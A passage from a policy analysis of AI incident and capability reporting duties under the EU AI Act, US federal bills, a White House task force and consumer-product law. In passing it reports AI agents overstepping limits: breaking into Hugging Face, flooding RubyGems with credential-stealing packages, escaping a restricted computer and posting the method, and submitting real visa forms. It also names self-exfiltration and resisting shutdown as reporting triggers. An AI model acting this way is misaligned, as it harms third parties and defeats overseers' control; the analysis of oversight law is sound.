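The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

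- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

A developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it cannot wait for its investigation to establish the cause. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

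The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the Code, which asks for the incident's dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. A developer that used the template to report the discovery of a dangerous capability would have to leave most of these fields blank.

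The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss either. But a developer may have to include data on near misses when it reports an actual incident, and it may also have to revise its other safety documents after a near miss.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and the most serious disruptions.

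### The argument over the definition

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) argues that the whole duty to report serious incidents involving AI models depends on a definition written for AI systems. The Act treats a model as a component and a system as the product built around it. Legislators drafted the rules for systems first and added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared, but never adapted the definition of a serious incident to models.

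LawAI checks the Hugging Face break-in against the four kinds of harm and finds that only serious harm to property could plausibly apply. But in the context of AI systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to tell the AI Office about the attack, though it reported it anyway.

The Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the Code's five-day deadline also covers them. LawAI argues that these breaches include attacks by a model, though the guidelines could be read as covering only attacks on one. It points out that the guidelines also mention self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, and that the Code lists hacking by models among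 the risks developers must manage.

This is a sensible reading of the duty's purpose, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A company facing a large fine could argue that it was entitled to rely on the Act's own definition. LawAI also reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of an episode in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby language, with hundreds of packages. Some packages tried to steal users' credentials. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not notify the Office, though LawAI does not claim to know.

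It is also unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the Act applies mainly to models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model chiefly responsible for the attack. LawAI argues that the incident was still reportable because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. The case for a duty to report would have been weaker if every agent had run on the unreleased model.

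LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count, and to cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. It would also extend the duty to "material increases" in the other risks the Code specifies, notably those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This comes close to a duty to report capabilities. If a developer found that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have found a material increase in biological risk, even if nobody had tried to make one with the model's help.

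Read literally, the proposal would treat hacking less strictly than biological risks. LawAI deals with hacking through breaches and near misses, and a well-contained test produces neither. A finding like the one about Mythos Preview might therefore go unreported, while an equally contained biological finding would be reported to the EU. Adding hacking to the list would fix this. LawAI suggests that the existing Act, interpreted according to its purpose, could already cover the other risks. That seems hard to reconcile with the words "leads to" when a finding has led to nothing, so new legislation would be safer than new guidelines.

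### Notifying the Commission of a new model

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will. This duty applies even if the model has caused no harm.

The condition is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. In practice, the presumption based on computing power usually determines whether a model meets this condition. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can know before the model exists that the run will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. The notification may therefore arrive months before anyone has tested whether the model can hack.

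The developer must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition, which an estimate of computing power would normally do. It has a reason to send test results only if it wants to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, so the results it sends would be reassuring.

A test could trigger the duty by showing that a model trained with less computing power matches the best models. This may become more common as training grows more efficient. But the notification would concern the model's general ability, which a developer could show with ordinary benchmarks without mentioning that the model can break into hospital networks.

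Officials do learn from the notification that a model is coming, and can then ask about it, but this may become less useful as the number of notifications grows. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would cover about five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. An official who receives hundreds of notifications, all reporting training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations, will have trouble telling which models to ask about.

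### Model Reports

A company that has signed the Code must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, the Code requires the company to assess the risk of "cyber offence", whatever kind of model it has built. The Code's description of that risk includes automated discovery of software flaws and generation of exploits, which is almost exactly what Mythos Preview could do.

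The report must contain all test results relevant to understanding each such risk and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company must also compare how much risk the model poses with safeguards in place and how much it poses when testers have drawn out its full ability, and justify its decision to go ahead.

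This is far more than the summaries California requires. The AI Office also receives the Model Report without redactions, except for those required by national security laws that apply to the company. If the US government restricted details of what a model could attack, American developers might use that exception to redact them, even though European officials would need those details most.

Developers must submit a Model Report when they release a model, whether or not anyone has been harmed, so the report can include findings that incident reporting misses. A developer could still describe an alarming result in bland language deep in the report. But omitting the result would be much harder, and officials can use the samples to check the description against what the model produced.

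The weakness is timing, because the company need not give the AI Office the report until it places the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full version can come up to 15 business days later. In that case, the company must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

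For a model released on 7 April 2026, the full report could have arrived as late as 28 April. An interim report that honestly justified releasing a model like Mythos Preview would have to discuss hacking, but the detailed results could come up to three weeks after customers got the model.

A company may also discover a capability after release, perhaps because customers give the model new tools. If the discovery materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the company must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Of the European rules, this comes closest to a duty to report a capability, because the discovery itself triggers it. However, it applies to models already on the market, and the Code sets no fixed deadline for completing the update.

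Meta and other companies that did not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's warning, in its guidelines, that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office could obtain the same test results through such requests, but only if it knew to ask for them.

### Mythos Preview under the European rules

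Suppose a signatory had made the Mythos Preview finding in the six weeks before Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026.

The developer would have had no incident to report. It would probably have notified the Commission of the model earlier, during or before training, when it did not yet know how well the model could hack. The Model Report would then have been the main way to report this ability, and whether one was due would have depended on where the first users were.

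Some Project Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement. Supplying a model to an organisation in the EU for commercial use could count as placing it on the market, even if few others can get it. The report could therefore have been due in March if a European partner had early access for commercial use, but it might not have been due at all if only American organisations used the model in America.

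A developer that found its model too dangerous to release anywhere would owe no Model Report for it. The Code requires the developer to hold back or restrict the model, including its own use of it, until the risks are acceptable. But it does not require the developer to tell the AI Office that it has done so. California's transparency reports have the same gap.

Two other documents might have given the AI Office some warning. Each signatory must write a framework that divides each of the four specified risks, including hacking, into tiers based on what a model can do, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must show the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. A Model Report for an existing model must also describe broadly how the company expects its next models to differ.

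Officials could therefore learn in January that a company expected a large jump in hacking ability by summer, but might not learn in March that it had come early. If a finding materially changes the risks, the company may have to reassess its framework, and it would send the AI Office any resulting update with an explanation. But if the framework had already anticipated such a model, the company could conclude that it needed no update. The Code could close most of this gap with one more sentence requiring a company to tell the AI Office within a few days when any model, released or not, reaches a new tier.

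It is also unclear how much the AI Office could do with an early report. It supervises developers and does not fix browser vulnerabilities, and the Code has no provision for passing a Model Report to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Even so, the European rules would do better on the common test than the American state laws, because a signatory that released the model in the EU would have to give a regulator its detailed results before release or soon after.

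### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as officials' first choice, with the formal powers held in reserve. A company could use such a dialogue to mention a finding early, though nothing obliges it to.

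According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent infringement is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a company with turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, and the Code is only one way of complying with it. If a signatory left a hacking result out of its Model Report, the Commission would therefore probably have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

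The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the obligations for many high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It does not postpone the duties on developers of the most capable models, and the Commission's current text shows no changes to Articles 52 and 101. The package also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing an AI system when the same company developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The AI Office will therefore see both a developer's model and the chatbot the developer sells.

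*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a separate set of procedural rules from the European Commission, lets officials demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have. With that access, the AI Office could discover a dangerous capability for itself. In an emergency, the rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

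The Commission can use that emergency power only if it has made an initial finding that the company infringed the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The US Commerce Department did not need a violation to restrict Anthropic's models in June. A European developer that has followed the rules is therefore somewhat better protected when it reports a dangerous model, although the Commission can still ask it to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed.

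### Confidentiality without immunity

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* shows that this includes source code. The Code extends the same protection to information that signatories send to the AI Office, so a Model Report should not reach competitors.

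A report made to EU regulators could still reach the US government. LawAI points out that Article 78(5) lets them share information with their American counterparts under suitable confidentiality arrangements. This would be useful if a US company had told EU regulators about a flaw-finding model but had not told CISA. The company might worry more about what the Commerce Department would do with the report.

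Confidentiality also does not stop the Commission from using a report against the company that wrote it. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cites the Commission's template for the same point. But the Commission can still rely on the facts in a report if they show that the company skipped a required assessment.

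A developer that comes forward cannot count on a lower fine for doing so. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, what is proportionate, and the commitments a company has made, including those in the Code. The article does not mention self-reporting or cooperation, though the Commission might reduce a fine for either as a matter of proportionality.

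The Act treats companies that break its rules for AI *systems* more favourably than it treats model developers. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, notes that Article 99 requires authorities to consider a company's cooperation when they set fines for breaking the system rules. Authorities must also consider whether the company reported the infringement itself. There is no obvious reason to reward candour from the maker of a recruitment tool but not from the developer of a model that can attack power stations.

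The procedural rules of July 2026 contain no immunity or leniency programme either. LawAI suggests a safe harbour for companies that report. It also suggests a softer version, in which the AI Office would announce that it will treat these companies as acting in good faith and concentrate on monitoring them. This version would need only new guidance, but it would not bind national courts, where an injured person would sue.

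Since August 2026, staff whose contracts come under EU law have been protected from retaliation when they report breaches of the Act, according to Kodama and Chen, and the AI Office runs an online channel for them. Discovering a dangerous capability is not a breach, but the Code goes further and describes a company with a healthy risk culture as one that does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks. It offers this as an example of good practice, though, so an engineer might find it weak protection.

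### Test results in European courts

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may make it easier for injured people to obtain a developer's internal test results. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

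European courts have traditionally ordered companies to hand over far fewer documents than American courts. Article 9 of the Directive narrows that difference. Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU in January 2027 and has a report on file showing that the model can break into hospital networks. In June a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient suffers lasting injury because surgeons cannot operate.

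If the patient sues the developer, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets do not automatically prevent disclosure, although the court can limit who sees them. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

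The patient could still lose. She would have to persuade the court that a model is defective because it did what a criminal wanted, and it is not yet clear how courts will approach that. The hospital could not claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can.

The test report would support her argument that people were entitled to expect stronger safeguards against a known danger. It would also weaken a defence available in most EU countries, under which a company escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer can hardly use this defence when its own engineers had recorded the defect.

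Article 78 would probably not help the developer, because it restricts the authorities that receive a Model Report, while the patient would be asking for the developer's own copy and the test results behind it. A signatory must keep detailed records of its tests for at least ten years after release. Claims under the Directive normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, so the evidence should usually still exist.

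Mythos Preview came too early for these rules, but they will cover any new model released in the EU after 9 December. They weaken the incentive to report, but by less than one might expect, because a court could order disclosure of the test results whether or not the company had told the AI Office. A candid Model Report adds the company's own explanation of how dangerous it thought the model was and why it went ahead, and a careful lawyer would want that explanation to be short.

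EU competition law has a solution to the same problem. When a member of a cartel confesses to the Commission in return for leniency, national courts cannot order anyone to disclose the confession to people suing for damages. They can still order disclosure of ordinary business documents that exist independently of the confession. An equivalent use limit for Model Reports would let a developer write frankly to the AI Office, and the patient could still obtain the original test results.

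## Federal bills in the US Congress

Under the state laws and the EU AI Act, a developer can often wait until it releases a model before telling a government what the model can do, and officials can use what they learn against the developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, would instead require some developers to report dangerous capabilities within seven days and would limit how anyone could use the reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026.

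In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would let the government halt a dangerous model, but it would protect reports much less.

Both bills went to committee, and neither had become law by September. At that time, Merken and Scarcella identified no federal law specifically for companies developing highly capable AI. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though a member could reintroduce it.

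### What developers would report under H.R. 9477

The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to decide which developers the law covers, by setting thresholds for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety and designating the models and developers that meet them. The bill sets no minimum for revenue or computing power. A start-up with little revenue and a very dangerous model could therefore face a fine that it would not face under California's law.

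A covered developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of the following had occurred:

- A model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have.
- Someone steals a model's weights, gains unauthorised access to them or makes a credible attempt at theft, or a model tries to copy its own weights out.
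- A model has capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure.
- A model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, in a way that could have serious implications for security or safety.
- A model has capabilities that could materially help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
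- One of these harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but luck or an outsider prevented it.
- Any other capability or incident that the Secretary adds by regulation.

The cyberattack and weapons triggers do not require an incident, so a test finding alone would be enough. The bill exempts some behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but only under the first trigger, so a developer could not use the exemption to avoid reporting the result of a hacking test.

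The bill lists capabilities as reportable activity and requires each report to describe "the relevant incident, behavior, or capability", so a company would have a weak argument that a capability does not "occur" in the way an event does. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, also lists dangerous capabilities first among the things developers would have to report.

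The designation requirement could cause more trouble, because the duty applies only to models the Secretary has designated. The developer in the common test has a new model that the Secretary may never have heard of. If Commerce listed models by name, it could not list a new one until someone told Commerce about it. Commerce could avoid this by designating all models that cross a threshold, including unreleased ones.

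If Commerce did so, H.R. 9477 would pass the common test. The cyberattack trigger covers finding and exploiting software flaws at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks, and Mythos Preview could find thousands of flaws and write working attacks. A developer that concluded by 30 March that its model met this trigger would have had to report by 6 April, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, so a developer in its position would probably have done so earlier.

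The bill does not require a developer to report before releasing a model. A company could confirm a capability on Monday, release the model on Wednesday and report the following Monday. However, the Secretary would have to require faster reports for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm, and that requirement would probably cover this case.

The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe $60 million, far above California's maximum. Commerce could also subpoena company records, which might reveal test results a developer had hidden.

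Commerce might receive too many reports. The cyberattack trigger applies even if other models already have the same ability, and models have improved so quickly that nearly every new leading model might meet it. Congress could limit reports to findings that go beyond the best existing models, as Anthropic's promise to the government in June did. But a second developer that reached the same level with weaker safeguards would not have to report it.

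### How H.R. 9477 would protect a report

Reports would be exempt from disclosure under the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state and local laws. Submitting one would not waive trade-secret protection or attorney-client privilege.

The bill would also prevent anyone from demanding a report in litigation, or using it as evidence against the developer that submitted it, in any civil, criminal or administrative case. The same protection would cover any material the developer created solely to prepare the report. A separate clause would prohibit federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty.

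In the earlier example, a criminal attacks a hospital with a model whose developer had reported the danger in March, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers could not get the report, but they could still demand the engineers' original test results, because the company had not created those just for the report. The developer would face roughly the same legal risk as if it had never reported. This seems fair, because the company would lose little by being candid but would still be liable for a reckless release.

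The protection covers only the developer that submitted the report, so prosecutors might use the report against the chief executive or another company that deployed the model. Liability for the underlying conduct remains if someone can establish it from information "obtained independently of the report", and lawyers would dispute what that means. Commerce could share a report with law enforcement agencies, which would have to respect the use limit. But if a prosecutor read about a test in the report and then subpoenaed the results, a court would have to decide whether the prosecutor had obtained them independently.

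Under a broad exception, Commerce or any other agency could also use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. Some exception is necessary, because there is little point in warning officials who are not allowed to act. But Commerce, which would receive the reports, also imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic's models in June. Despite the clause against using reports to regulate, it could argue that a similar order based on a developer's report would prevent a national security risk. The bill would therefore do little to reassure a developer that feared another export order more than a lawsuit. Congress could offer more reassurance by requiring Commerce, except in an emergency, to give a developer time to fix a reported problem before Commerce restricts the model.

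The Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A second deadline of 30 days seems, from the bill's wording, to cover only follow-up reports, so Congress might not learn of an initial report about a well-contained model until the developer updated it. The bill does not explicitly require the ten recipients to keep reports confidential, so a developer would also have to consider the chance of a leak.

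### Tiers and triggers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers and adds duties at each. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Report incidents and publish a report when it deploys a new model |
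| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish a risk framework, send risk summaries every three months and have an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

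A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. Developers in every tier could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to report an incident. But a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and earned nothing would not have to file risk summaries. It would stay in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending.

The Act's four kinds of reportable incident follow the state laws: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Unlike under the state laws, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was injured. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, although the Act does not define the term. The developer must report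 an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The finding in the common test would still fit none of the four categories.

### Indirect routes to a capability report

Commerce might still learn of the finding in other ways. A large developer's quarterly summaries would cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, as they do in California. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers hacking better than California's, because it includes help with making a "cyber weapon" even when a person directs the attack. But the next summary could be weeks away, and it need not cover what outsiders might do with the model. The Act also creates a confidential channel that large developers could use to report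 a catastrophic risk at any time, but they would not have to use it early.

A developer would also have to publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment under its framework. If it supplies the model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay publication but would have to send the report to Commerce by the time the confidential deployment begins. Project Glasswing resembles such a deployment. As under California's law, a report would have been due weeks before the April announcement only if the early partners were mainly securing their software rather than evaluating the model.

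For the very large developers, independent verifiers might provide another warning. A verifier would have access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. If "emergent model capabilities" led it to decide that its earlier favourable assessment was no longer valid, it would have to tell the developer and Commerce within seven days. This is the closest the Act comes to a trigger for capability discoveries. But the verifier would first have to find out about the capability, and the Act does not clearly require the developer to volunteer it. A verifier might also conclude that a developer keeping its model on isolated machines was still managing the risk well enough, and then it would not have to file a special report.

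The FRONTIER Act might therefore have alerted Commerce to a model like Mythos Preview before the public announcement, but mainly because outside partners had early access. If a developer gave no outsiders access to a similar model, Commerce might not learn of it until the next quarterly summary or the verifier's next report, which could be six months away.

A developer that reported would have little protection. Commerce would have to restrict incident reports and risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but the Act's explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only material from the verification process. For the other reports, a developer would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

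The Act also doesn't limit how reported information can be used. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and risk summaries, and could then sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. California's attorney general has already used OpenAI's disclosures against the company, so developers' lawyers would have good reason to keep these documents short.

The Act would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The developer that supplied its test results to the verifier would get no equivalent protection.

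### How a power to halt a model affects candour

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover development, deployment and the company's internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days after a preliminary determination. A final order would need a full written finding and could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

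The Act doesn't limit how the government can use a developer's report, so the report could supply the evidence for an order against the developer. Suppose a released model earns $10 million a day and its developer discovers that it has lost control of a copy. If the developer stays silent for 45 days, the maximum penalty for failing to report is about $45 million. If it reports and the Secretary suspends the model for 45 days, it loses $450 million in revenue. The expected loss from reporting would therefore exceed the maximum penalty if reporting raised the chance of suspension by more than ten percentage points. A company's finance department might start with this comparison, though it leaves out lawsuits and the possibility that officials would treat the company more harshly if they discovered its silence.

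In the common test, the incentive to stay silent is stronger in one way, because the Act does not require a capability to be reported immediately. A suspension would cost less at first, since the unreleased model earns no revenue yet. But an order could stop further work on the model. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained substantially on that model's outputs, so a developer might worry about losing its next generation of models too.

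The Act has safeguards that reduce this risk. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A company that reports a finding with a credible plan to contain it would therefore be in a better position than one that waits for officials to discover it. But courts could not normally review a provisional order, so a developer might have to comply with a mistaken one for up to 45 days.

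These safeguards would still improve on the export order of June 2026, which gave Anthropic no comparable process. The Act would also prevent any other federal official, including the President, from using another power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June order, which was based on the danger from foreign military intelligence users, and a future administration could make the same argument.

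### Pre-emption of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. This would displace most of the relevant parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would also prevent New York from using its rule-making power to require capability reports, because the Act's definition of incident reporting includes other events in a model's development or testing that bear on its potential to cause catastrophic harm.

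Developers would benefit from having one set of deadlines instead of several. But the pre-emption clause has no delayed start, while Commerce would have 180 days to create the system for receiving incident reports. A developer that lost control of a model in the meantime might have no working federal system to report to and no enforceable duty to report under state law.

States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so the Act would probably not block a similar case. States could even sue a developer based on what it had reported to Commerce, although the developer would be exempt from their own reporting duties.

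### Other proposals in Congress

Moran is also sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that they planned to introduce it on 23 July. The bill would require companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue to report incidents and build ways to shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Possible triggers include an AI's attempt to conceal its capabilities, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

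Fines could reach $20 million a day, far more than under either of the other two bills, so developers would risk more by staying silent. But Politico's account mentions no protection for the reports. If Congress passed both of Moran's bills, the exception in H.R. 9477 for preventing risks might let Homeland Security order a shutdown because of a report, even though no court could use that report to hold the developer liable.

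Senators have also discussed a duty of care for AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. This duty would not by itself require a developer to report a dangerous finding, but it could make its test results more important in later lawsuits, because they would help show which precautions were reasonable. Congress would then have more reason to add a use limit for reports.

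Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any federal framework must override state laws because differing rules are costly and confusing. That is a reasonable case for a single reporting system, but a government would learn less about dangerous models if the federal reporting duty were narrower than the state duties it replaced.

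### The White House demand for disclosure

The Trump administration has acted faster than Congress. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

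Five days later Anthropic told the task force about the unintended actions it had found in its tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It sent 20 visa applications in all. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

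The task force responded the same day by publicly stating that all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called the process "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

The demand has a weak legal basis. The full statement, included in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, apparently the accord that Trump signed with AI executives in September and has called "morally binding". A memorandum could at most bind the companies that signed it, but the demand applies to every AI company. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce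 the demand or punish a company that ignored it.

A company might comply anyway, because the officials making the demand have other powers. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can investigate misleading claims about safety. But those powers also make reporting riskier. The task force offered no immunity and no limit on how reported information could be used, and it told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. A lawyer for another developer would notice that the task force publicly described the events Anthropic had just reported as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems.

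The demand concerns incidents, so it would not cover the common test, but it may become broader. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system through which laboratories can warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. He could include dangerous capabilities among the "other issues". However, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and without legislation the system could not protect a developer from a state attorney general or a private lawsuit.

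### Voluntary federal practices

On 16 October, NIST (the federal standards institute), NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, including limiting agents' internet access and notifying the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for isolated test environments.

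The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Both definitions are broader than California's, and the Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify as a control incident.

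The guidance would not cover the Mythos Preview finding, because the testers had told the model to look for flaws and write exploits. It more plausibly covers the earlier escape from a restricted computer, because nobody had told the model to post details of its method on public websites. A developer that followed the guidance exactly could therefore notify the government about the posts without mentioning the model's hacking ability.

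The guidance also encourages companies to create records that might later be used against them. According to Hoefer, it calls for preserving evidence, investigating root causes and writing reports after an incident. The agencies cannot make these records privileged in court by publishing voluntary guidance, so only legislation could reliably remove that risk.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists sharing incident information among areas for future work. Without waiting for Congress, the agencies could extend the guidance to capability discoveries by asking developers to notify them when a contained test shows a large jump in a dangerous ability. A cooperative developer might do so, but any developer could legally decline.

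## Consumer products: a duty to report hazards before harm

Congress has long required consumer product companies to make the kind of report that AI developers can decline to make. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, a company that learns its product is dangerous must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees such goods. The duty applies even if the product has hurt nobody and breaks no safety rule.

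### What a company must report

The duty covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Under the U.S. Code, they must inform the CPSC immediately once they have information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions about a product on the market:

- It breaks a safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has relied in place of a rule.
- It contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, meaning a substantial risk of injury to the public.
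- It creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

A product can meet every rule and still have a dangerous defect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019), which sets out the CPSC's interpretation of the duty, gives the example of a power tool sold without adequate safety warnings. The tool is defective even though nobody has reported an injury. Complaints, lawsuits, engineering data and test reports can all trigger the duty, so a bad result in a company's own laboratory may be enough.

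A company must report even if it is not certain, as long as its information supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create the hazard. The CPSC states in its guidance for businesses that the law does not require anyone to have been harmed, and its staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report."

### Deadlines and imputed knowledge

A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If it is unsure whether the information qualifies, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The regulations also allow up to five working days for the information to get from an employee to the chief executive or the official responsible for reporting. A company that used every allowance would have about 16 working days. If an engineer saw an alarming test result on Monday 2 March 2026, the report would be due by about 24 March.

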